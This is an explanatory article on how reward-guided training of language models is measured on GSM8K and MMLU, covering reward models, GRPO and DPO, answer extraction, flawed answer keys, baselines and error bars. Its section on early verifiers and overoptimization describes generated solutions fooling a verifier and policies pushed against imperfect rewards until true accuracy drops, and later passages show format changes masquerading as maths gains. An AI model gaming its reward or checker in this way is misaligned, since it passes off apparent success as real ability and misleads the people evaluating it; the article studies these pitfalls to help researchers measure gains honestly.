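# Evaluating reward-model-guided training of language models on GSM8K and MMLU

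## How reward-guided training works and what the two tests contain

Reward-guided training begins after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of documents and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating written examples. Developers have the model write answers, score each answer, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score comes either from a reward model, which is a second model trained to rate answers, or from a short program that checks the final answer against a known correct one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT.

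Developers commonly measure the effect of this training by comparing the model's accuracy on fixed tests before and after. Two common tests are GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For example, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that a 7-billion-parameter maths model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. How much such a gain matters depends on the reward used in training and on what the test contains.

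### One round of training

The model under training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer to a question a probability. The copy saved just before the training begins is the starting checkpoint. A round of training then goes like this:

1. The policy receives a batch of questions and writes one or more answers to each. It samples at random from its own probabilities, so two answers to the same question can differ.
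2. The reward model or the answer checker gives every answer a number.
3. An update algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly. Tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes) from high-scoring answers become more probable in that context, and tokens from low-scoring answers less so.
4. The updated policy moves on to the next batch.

The policy learns only from its own attempts, without any worked solutions, so an answer it never samples can never receive a reward. It also trains on the same questions many times. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that training with an answer checker can run for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions, whereas training to imitate written examples takes one or two.

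### Where the score comes from

A preference reward model starts from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. The usual way to turn such picks into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write x for the question, y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. The loss that training drives down is

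loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 units above the rejected one, it is predicting the person's choice with probability 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two equally the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 2 units the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A rise in average reward during training therefore has no natural unit, and it can't be read as a rise in accuracy or compared with another reward model's scores. The formula also doesn't include correctness. The reward model learns whatever predicted the choices in its training data, which on a maths question may include a tidy layout.

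Maths answers can be checked more directly. A program extracts the final number from the answer, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward, and training with it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program gives no extra credit for layout, but it also doesn't check the reasoning, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number still scores 1.

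Some learned reward models for maths are trained on solutions labelled right or wrong instead of on preferences. An outcome reward scores the whole answer, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) fits both into one formula by treating every token as an action that may carry a reward. Every token but the last carries zero under an outcome reward, whereas the last token of each step carries a score under a process reward. The policy learns to raise the total in both cases, but a single score at the end of a long solution gives the update algorithm no information about which line went wrong.

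### The objective and its KL term

All these scores stand in for the true reward, the thing the designer wants, which on these tests is usually a correct answer. A learned reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was fitted to, and a policy that chases its score will drift towards stranger ones. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for drifting:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

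KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting checkpoint π₀. To estimate it, one samples answers y to prompts x from the policy and averages log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the policy is four times as likely as the starting checkpoint to give an answer, that answer's term in the average is log 4, about 1.39.

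The coefficient β sets the price of moving, and its effect is easy to underrate. Lambert derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly: it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the starting checkpoint is right a quarter of the time on some question. Its odds of being right are 1 to 3, and the optimum multiplies those odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the policy ends up right 48% of the time, with β = 0.5 it is 71%, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.9%. So a small β permits almost anything that the reward favours. The formula also only reweights answers that the starting checkpoint could already produce; it adds none. (Real training stops well short of this optimum.)

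*DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, but many later recipes have no KL term. Lambert reports that the penalty became less common as verifiable rewards spread, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools while solving maths problems, omits it. Dropping the penalty makes some sense with verifiable rewards, because an exact checker is harder to exploit than a learned model. But without it, nothing in the objective ties the policy to its starting checkpoint, so it becomes more important to test what else changed.

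### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older standard method. It relies on the "advantage", which is how much better an answer turned out than expected. A value model supplies the expectation. This is an extra network, typically about the size of the policy, that predicts the coming reward at each token. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability at sampling time, and it clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to keep each update small. With a band of 0.2, once a token from a good answer has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further in the same round does not improve the training objective. *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical result, in which PPO with an outcome reward model took a 7-billion-parameter maths model from 77.9%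 to 81.8% on GSM8K.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, throws out the value model. The policy answers the same question several times, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer receives that same advantage. The clipping works as in PPO. The KL term, if there is one, goes straight into the loss, where PPO normally subtracts it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. The right-or-wrong version is now standard enough that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 from the start.

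Take 8 answers to one question, 2 of them correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update pushes hard towards the two correct answers and more gently away from the six wrong ones, and the pushes sum to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The same arithmetic for other groups of 8:

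| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no training signal for that question. If a policy has a 90% chance of answering each easy problem correctly, it will get all eight answers right 43% of the time, and nearly half of that data will provide no signal. A single correct answer to a hard question gets the largest advantage in the table. Lambert describes a dispute over dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping this step because it inflates the weight of questions that the policy nearly always gets right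 or nearly always gets wrong, but dropping it also shrinks the advantage of those rare correct answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the formula for the best policy can be turned round, so that β × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) itself acts as the reward. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

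loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

which developers can minimise directly on a fixed file of chosen and rejected answers. It is much simpler to run than PPO. The weak spot is that the answers in the file often come from some other model, or from an earlier version of this one, so the policy gets no feedback on the mistakes it makes now.

Best-of-n samples n answers from the policy, without training it, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Sampling takes n times as much compute at every use, but the method isolates what the reward model contributes, and researchers often run it as a baseline for the training methods.

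### GSM8K and the first verifiers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, also used best-of-n. The team at OpenAI wanted a test with easy mathematics that large models of the day still failed. They hired people to write about 8,500 math word problems and asked them not to reuse settings or templates. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. The problems take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. The team judged that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, except the small share with errors in the problem or the answer key.

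The exact split is 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. One point on the test is therefore about 13 problems, and the 5.3-point gain in *DeepSeekMath* is about 70. An invented problem in the same manner:

> A florist buys 5 bunches of 12 tulips. She puts 8 tulips in each of 6 vases and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does she get for the tulips she sells?

She has 60 tulips, uses 48, and sells the remaining 12 for $24. The expected answer is 24, and the model has no options to choose from, so guessing scores close to zero. A mistake in any step usually makes the final answer wrong. The model also needs to write out its steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

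To improve on weak models, they added a verifier, which later writers would call an outcome reward model. They first fine-tuned a generator, a version of GPT-3, on the training problems for two passes. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier on those labels to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain they equated with a 30-fold increase in model size.

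"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall, which the paper attributes to solutions that fooled the verifier. The similar problem in training is called overoptimization, where the policy is trained so far against an imperfect reward that the true reward starts to drop. The paper also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggests that verifiers may often have relied on coarse cues instead of really checking the work.

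Other parts of *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* are out of date. It extrapolated from plain fine-tuning and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the GSM8K test. Less than three years later, *DeepSeekMath* reported a 7-billion-parameter model that solved more than 88%.

### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built MMLU to find out how much a model had picked up from its general reading. Students collected the questions by hand from freely available sources online, including practice papers for professional and university exams. The origin is convenient and also a liability, since the same pages may sit in the training data of any later model. The subjects run from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. The test set holds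 14,079 questions, so one point is about 141 of them. Every question has four options. An invented one, in the style of the economics questions:

> A central bank sells government bonds to commercial banks. What is the most direct effect?
> (A) Commercial banks' reserves fall
> (B) Income tax revenue rises
> (C) Import tariffs fall
> (D) The government's budget deficit widens

The answer is A. A model that picks letters at random will score about 25%, so scores overstate the share of questions a model can answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores about k + (1 − k)/4. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, so by this simple formula it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. The smaller GPT-3 models scored at chance level. People without special training, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical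 Turk, scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%.

MMLU tests calculation as well as factual knowledge. Several subjects, such as physics and college mathematics, require it, so getting better at maths can raise a model's overall score. In *DeepSeekMath*, a small model of 1.3 billion parameters went from 24.5% to 32.3% on MMLU after further training on mathematical text alone. That training used ordinary text prediction with no reward, but the gain shows that the two tests overlap.

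### What each test is for, and where scores stand in 2026

Reports on reward-guided training usually use the two tests for different purposes. The training often aims to improve maths. *DeepSeekMath* drew its training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and lists both as in-domain tests. This is legitimate as long as the test problems are kept out of training, but it means that a gain on GSM8K measures improvement on the kind of problem the policy practised.

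MMLU is mostly used to check that training has not reduced a model's general knowledge. A policy trained on arithmetic for weeks might get worse at law, and training towards human preferences can reduce general ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing whether further training damages a model's safety, uses MMLU alongside its other measures to track general knowledge. Developers hope the MMLU score will stay the same. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open model whose reinforcement learning used only maths questions, as a case where general abilities did not decline across a broad set of tests.

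Neither test is still useful for comparing the strongest models. *DeepSeekMath* already listed GPT-4 at 92.0% and Google's Gemini Ultra at 94.4% on GSM8K in early 2024. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, have since saturated the older tests, and that most tests level off at 90–95% because some of the answer keys are wrong. At that level, a difference between two leading models' scores reflects the faulty questions more than the models' abilities. Frontier developers moved first to graduate-level science questions and recent competition maths, and now use long professional tasks such as repairing real software. Lambert calls one MMLU question "Internet trivia more than intelligence", but grants that the test tracked knowledge from pretraining well.

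The two tests are now used mainly in research on small open models, which still have room to improve. The 7-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues trained started at 77.9%, and weaker starting models are easy to find. The teaching code for Lambert's book runs a complete GSM8K experiment, and he suggests that readers build a reinforcement-learning version for a model with under a billion parameters. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model family, included MMLU among the tests on which it measured run-to-run noise. Both tests suit small laboratories because GSM8K comes with its own training set, a program can mark either test in minutes, and years of published scores are available for comparison. Harder or newer substitutes exist, including MMLU-Pro and newly written versions of GSM8K, but much of the published evidence on reward-guided training comes from the original tests.

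## Scoring the answers

Besides the model, a GSM8K or MMLU score depends on the prompt, the length limit and the program that reads the answers. Changing any of these three can move the score by more than reward-guided training usually does. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test several times, changing only the length limit, and its score ranged from 0.08% to 93.18%. A score near zero is obviously wrong, but smaller errors of this kind are hard to spot, and they produce false gains whenever they lower the starting checkpoint's score more than the trained policy's.

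### Prompt and length on GSM8K

The solutions that come with GSM8K end with four hash signs and the final number, as in "#### 24". If the prompt contains a few solved problems in this style, a model will usually copy the ending. Without these examples, it is unlikely to write the hash signs unless the prompt includes an instruction to do so. The examples matter most for a starting checkpoint that has had little training in following instructions. Some evaluation tools use a different ending. EvalScope, for example, prompts the model to put its GSM8K answer inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around a result.

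The chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, but it can also carry instructions that the evaluator never typed. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) points out that the default template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that many reinforcement-learning papers start from, includes a system message asking for a boxed answer. An evaluator who uses this template may therefore request a specific format without realizing it. The Decoder reports that Qwen2.5 models' scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the harder MATH test, drop steeply when the template changes.

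A length limit that is too short lowers the score because a cut-off answer has no final number. In Verma's runs, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the answers and gave a score of 51.55%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% were cut off and the score was 92.04%, and doubling the limit again added about one point. When Verma switched on the model's long reasoning mode and kept the 256-token limit, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning, never reached an answer, and scored 8.4%. Reward-guided training often changes the length of answers, so a limit that suits the starting checkpoint may be too short for the trained policy. The share of each model's answers that hit the limit shows whether this has happened.

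Stopping rules can do similar damage. *Your First Task*, the beginner's guide to the widely used open-source testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, includes a sample GSM8K task that stops the model at the first blank line. That works for a model that imitates compact worked examples, but a chat model that puts a blank line between steps would lose everything after its first step. The software that runs the model can also affect accuracy. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs.

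### Reading the final number

Evaluators mostly use one of two rules to find the answer in the text. The strict rule accepts only a number in the official format. According to *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026), the official GSM8K code searches for four hash signs, one space and then digits, so it rejects both "Answer: 6" and "#### $6". The flexible rule takes the last number in the text.

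The florist problem from the previous section has the answer 24. Here are five ways in which a model that has solved it might finish:

| End of the answer | Strict rule | Last-number rule |
|---|---|---|
| "That leaves 12 tulips, so she gets $24." | wrong | right |
| "That leaves 12 tulips. #### 24" | right | right |
| "That leaves 12 tulips. #### $24" | wrong | right |
| "She gets $24 for the other 12." | wrong | wrong (reads 12) |
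| "#### 24", then "Confidence: 95%" | right | wrong (reads 95) |

The confidence line comes from *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on running models faster by skipping some of their layers. The paper compared a modified model with the original on GSM8K. The modified model added a confidence line to about 3% of its answers, while the original, under a chat template, broke the strict format on about a fifth of its answers. As a result, the modified model scored 5.31 points above the original under the strict rule and 5.53 points below it under the last-number rule. *vSkipper* then applied the strict rule wherever that rule found a number and the last-number rule everywhere else, which put the modified model 3.26 points behind.

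Other evaluations show gaps of this size or larger. *zip2zip++* (2026), which studies text compression for language models, reports that the small model Phi-3.5-mini scores 37% on GSM8K under strict extraction and 75% under flexible extraction. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same paper scored higher under the strict rule (66%) than under the last-number rule (49%), because on 275 of the 1,319 test problems it answered correctly and then carried on with an unrelated new problem. Verma scored one stored set of Qwen3-8B answers three ways and got 90.37% with the last number, 87.87% with the strict rule, and 54.59% with a loose pattern that searched for answer phrases and equals signs.

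Developers who test many models tend to build longer lists of fallback rules. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a GSM8K extractor that looks for the hash marker, then "ANSWER:", then "answer is", then other phrases, and finally a number at the end of the text. The team reported both a strict and a looser score because Gemma 3 models did badly under strict scoring. Using such a list is reasonable if it is the same for both models in a comparison, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a different rule may end up extracting each model's answers.

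### How learning the format looks like learning maths

Suppose a starting checkpoint solves 80% of the GSM8K problems but writes the hash marker on only 60% of its answers, whether or not they are right. Its strict score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If it still solves 80% after training but writes the marker 98% of the time, its strict score rises to 78.4%, a gain of 30.4 points that comes entirely from formatting.

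Training can easily teach this, because the reward program is often a strict extractor too. The GSM8K reward code in XTuner, a training library, uses the strict rule by default. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers the florist problem eight times and gets 24 every time, but writes the marker in only two of the answers. The rewards are then the same as in the earlier example, where two of the eight answers were correct. GRPO pushes the policy towards the two marked answers and away from the other six, as if their arithmetic were wrong. Since the arithmetic is the same in all eight, the update mostly teaches the policy to write the marker.

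*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme real example from a different kind of training, which used no reward and was meant to shorten Qwen3-8B's reasoning. It re-scored the model's stored MATH-500 answers from before and after that training. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the original model usually boxed its answer and often left that line out. A scorer that read only the "Answer:" line and compared text put the model at 18.55% before training and 84.97% after, a gain of 66 points. Adding a fallback that also read boxes reduced the gain to about 7.5 points. A scorer that read boxes and tested whether two expressions were mathematically equal gave 96.35% before and 93.00% after, a loss of 3.35 points. Part of that loss also came from scoring, because the trained model had begun to write some answers only on the "Answer:" line. Recovering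 those answers added 3.23 points to its score, so the model probably gained no mathematical ability from the training.

### Scoring MMLU

MMLU has two main scoring methods, which measure rather different things. In the older one, the evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:", compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. The model generates no text, so this method takes little compute and needs no answer extractor or length limit. A variant compares the probability of each option's full wording, often correcting for length.

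The drawback of letter scoring is that the model can't reason before it answers. A policy trained to reason at length might begin almost every reply with a word like "Let". On the central-bank question from the previous section, it might give 91% of its probability to such words, 4% to B and 3% to A. Its answer is then scored as B, which is wrong, even if it would have reached A by reasoning. Training can therefore lower the score by changing only the style of the model's replies, without any loss of knowledge.

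The alternative is to let the model reason and then extract the answer letter from its output. This is closer to how people use these models, but it has all the extraction problems of GSM8K. It also gives the trained policy a chance to use better reasoning on subjects that need calculation. Changing one word in the lm-evaluation-harness command switches between the methods, so two reports can name the same test and tool but have measured different things.

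The order of the options matters when a model favours one letter. A policy that picks C whenever it is uncertain gains or loses points depending on how often C is correct, and training can change this tendency. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, can shuffle the options and reverse the shuffle before scoring. Both models should get the same option order for each question.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose how to average scores across MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging over questions gives more weight to subjects with more questions, while averaging over subjects weights them all equally. Professional law has roughly 1,500 of the 14,079 test questions, so a 10-point drop in law lowers the average over questions by about 1.1 points and the average over subjects by less than 0.2. In a subject with 100 questions, the same drop lowers the average over questions by 0.07 points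 and the average over subjects by 0.18. If two reports use different methods, that alone may explain a difference of a few tenths of a point between their scores.

### How much of an MMLU gain can be format

Lyu measured the effect of format on released models. He tested four pairs, each made up of a 7-billion-parameter base model and a version that the SimpleRL project had trained from it with verifiable rewards on maths. Two pairs shared a base model, so there were seven models in all. Each answered questions from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lyu then extracted answers from the same outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public evaluation code and once with his own, which accepted a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

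The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. Pooled over all comparisons, 82% of the reported gain disappeared. The base models had usually given their answers in sentences such as "The correct answer is B", and training moved many of them into boxes. Among the outputs that Lyu's extractor could read, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. To check that his extractor hadn't caused the result, Lyu had language models read a sample of the answers without being told which model wrote them. By their readings, 77% of the reported gain disappeared.

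The four-fifths reduction does not apply to every published MMLU gain. Most of the effect came from extractors that look for a boxed answer first, and Lyu chose to pair them with these tests. With an extractor that also read letters in the text, the format share of the measured gains was 56%. On a 32-billion-parameter pair from another project, the share was about 2%, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked. The effect did not appear on GSM8K with extractors that read the last box, because both models in each pair boxed nearly all their maths answers. Still, a gain can depend almost entirely on the extractor. On one pair's ARC-Challenge outputs, the public extractors gave gains of 30.6, 1.0 and −1.8 points.

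Any project that extracts answer letters from generated text could have the same problem. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 multiple-choice results from outside the training domain. Of these, 13 were scored from generated text, one was scored from option probabilities, and three had no stated method. Re-scoring stored answers takes little work, and lm-evaluation-harness can run several extractors over one set of outputs. The most useful first check is the share of the starting checkpoint's answers in which the extractor finds anything.

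### Errors in the checker

After extracting an answer, a program has to decide whether the answer matches the key. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the program accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three common rule-based maths checkers. They had models answer problems from four maths training sets and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000.

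On answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99. Their average recalls were 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93, so the weakest rejected about one correct answer in seven. One checker rejected 45° when the answer key had π/4. On general science questions, where answers vary more in wording and units, recall was between 0.35 and 0.58.

With precision this high, measured accuracy is roughly true accuracy multiplied by recall. If a policy solves 80% of the problems both before and after training, but learns to write answers in a form that raises recall from 0.86 to 0.93, its measured accuracy rises 5.6 points, from 68.8% to 74.4%. A fall in recall can also hide progress. Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger models. If true accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while recall falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the measured gain is 6.8 points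 instead of 10.

Huang and colleagues did not measure recall on GSM8K, so these figures don't transfer directly to it. GSM8K answers are plain numbers and MMLU answers are letters, so comparing them with the reference answers leaves little room for error once the right text has been extracted. Extraction is probably the larger risk on both tests. The comparison matters more on tests such as MATH, which often appear in the same results table, and in training, where a checker's mistakes become part of the reward.

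Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected evidence from 58 studies that suggests a checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. In one audit, four configurations of popular maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten, mathematically identical answers. Using a language model as the checker reduces some of these errors but introduces others. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a language-model checker had a false-positive rate of 33.6%. Checkers also affect published rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that some models rose 200 places or more after the company replaced its leaderboard's maths checker.

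### Starting scores that were too low

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Several had reported large gains with little or no correct feedback. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in the model's official release or in a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers' scores were well below the official or standardised ones, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

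The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random ones. It scored the starting model at about 49%, but Chandak and colleagues used 64.3%, and two other reinforcement-learning papers also reported about 64%. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be 13.5 points with correct rewards and 6.1 with random ones. Format may explain a good part of the original gains, since *Spurious Rewards* also found that rewarding the model merely for writing a box produced about half the gain of correct rewards.

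Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the essay's complaints about the other six papers. One complaint, about *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, involves GSM8K directly. That paper trained a model to be more certain of its own answers, but the starting model had scored badly because it didn't follow the GSM8K answer format. With boxed answers, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one. A paper on training with a single example reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. The complaint was that sampling settings had lowered the starting score and that the two evaluations had used different procedures. INTUITOR, which rewards a model's confidence in its own output, did not beat its starting model's official score with worked examples in the prompt. For the remaining three papers, on training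 without answer checkers, entropy minimisation and self-training, the complaints are mostly about temperature and other sampling settings.

A reasonable objection to the essay is that it compares trained scores from one evaluation with starting scores from another, and a better prompt might have added 15 points to the trained model as well. When a reader raised this, Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-testing every model in one set-up would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also accepted that comparing a trained model without worked examples to a starting model with them is not entirely fair, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. The essay gives good reason to doubt the size of the reported gains, but it doesn't establish that the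 true gains were zero.

A starting score can also be wrong because it comes from the wrong model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), on training a multilingual model, first compared its policy with a checkpoint from one training pass too early. The changes were −0.78 points on MMLU and +40.00 on AIME 2025, a competition maths test. With the correct starting checkpoint, they were +9.47 and +1.46. The team had matched nearly all the earlier baseline scores but found the mistake only through the model's recorded file path.

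### Errors in the answer key

Some questions have no correct answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cow stalls and later has twenty. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

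Vendrow and colleagues give the error rate in GSM8K as 5%, but they removed 26 of the 300 problems they sampled and corrected the key for one more, which is 9%. GSM8K-Platinum, their later revision of the whole test, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 problems, which is consistent with the higher figure. That figure is a minimum, because the method misses any faulty problem on which every model agreed with the key.

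The effect on the ceiling depends on how often a model matches the key on faulty problems. Let e be the share of faulty problems, a the model's accuracy on sound ones, and m the rate at which it matches the key on faulty ones. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A model that answers every sound problem correctly and never matches a faulty key would score 95% if e is 5%, and 91% if e is 9%. Leading models had reached about 95% by early 2025. If e is 9%, they must have matched the key on at least 44% of the faulty problems. Some of those matches are legitimate, since an ambiguous question often has one natural reading, but a model could also have seen the published answers during training.

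Small differences near the ceiling are therefore hard to interpret. With e at 9%, about 119 of the test problems are faulty. A policy gains 1.8 points if it cuts its errors on sound problems from 4% to 2%, but it gains the same amount if it doesn't improve on sound problems and matches the answer key on 60% of the faulty ones instead of 40%. Random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. Rescoring the stored answers on the problems in GSM8K-Platinum distinguishes the two cases without rerunning either model.

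In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) re-checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and released them as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, which is about 900 in the test set. A model that answered every error-free question correctly and guessed at random on the others would score about 95%. Errors are more common in some subjects than in others. Vendrow and colleagues removed only 2 of 270 high-school maths questions, while Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A drop in a model's virology score after maths training is therefore weak evidence that it has forgotten virology.

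## Choosing a comparison and testing whether the gain is real

A gain that remains under consistent scoring may still have little to do with the reward. It could come from extra practice on the training problems, extra compute or luck. Researchers can test the first two explanations with further comparison models and the third with statistics.

### What to compare the trained policy with

Suppose a developer uses a process reward model to train a policy on the GSM8K training problems, and the policy's test score rises from 78% to 85%. The table gives invented scores for five comparisons.

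| Comparison | GSM8K score | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint, scored in the same way | 78% | Differences in prompt, length limit or extractor |
| Supervised training on the same problems | 82% | Practice on this kind of problem |
| Starting checkpoint with best-of-8, same reward model | 86% | Selection by the reward model, without training |
| Reinforcement learning with a plain answer check, same number of updates | 84% | Reinforcement learning with any sensible reward |
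| The same plain answer check, same total compute | 85.5% | Extra compute |

Comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint shows a total gain of 7 points, provided that the checkpoint's score isn't too low for the reasons in the previous section. Supervised training on the same problems and their written solutions produces 4 of those points. A closer control would train the starting checkpoint on its own correct answers, which uses the same problems and answer key but no reinforcement learning.

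Best-of-8 scores 86%, so the reward model could already select answers this good from the starting checkpoint's samples. Training was still useful because the policy now reaches 85% with one answer instead of eight. If best-of-8 had scored only 79%, the reward model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's 85% would need another explanation.

The last two rows matter most for a claim about the process reward model itself. With equal updates, it beats a short answer-checking program by a point. But it also uses compute, and if the developer spends that compute on more updates with the plain check, the plain check wins. (Training with random rewards is a further control, which the section on contamination covers.)

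### Sampling error

GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are a small sample of the problems that someone could have written in the same style, and another sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds the statistics of model testing on this idea. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 85% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,319), or 0.98 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 83.1% to 86.9%. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This is about 1.39 points when both scores are near 85%, so they must differ by about 2.7 points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. MMLU has more questions, so its standard error at 69% is only 0.39 points,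 and two independent scores near that level must differ by about 1.1 points.

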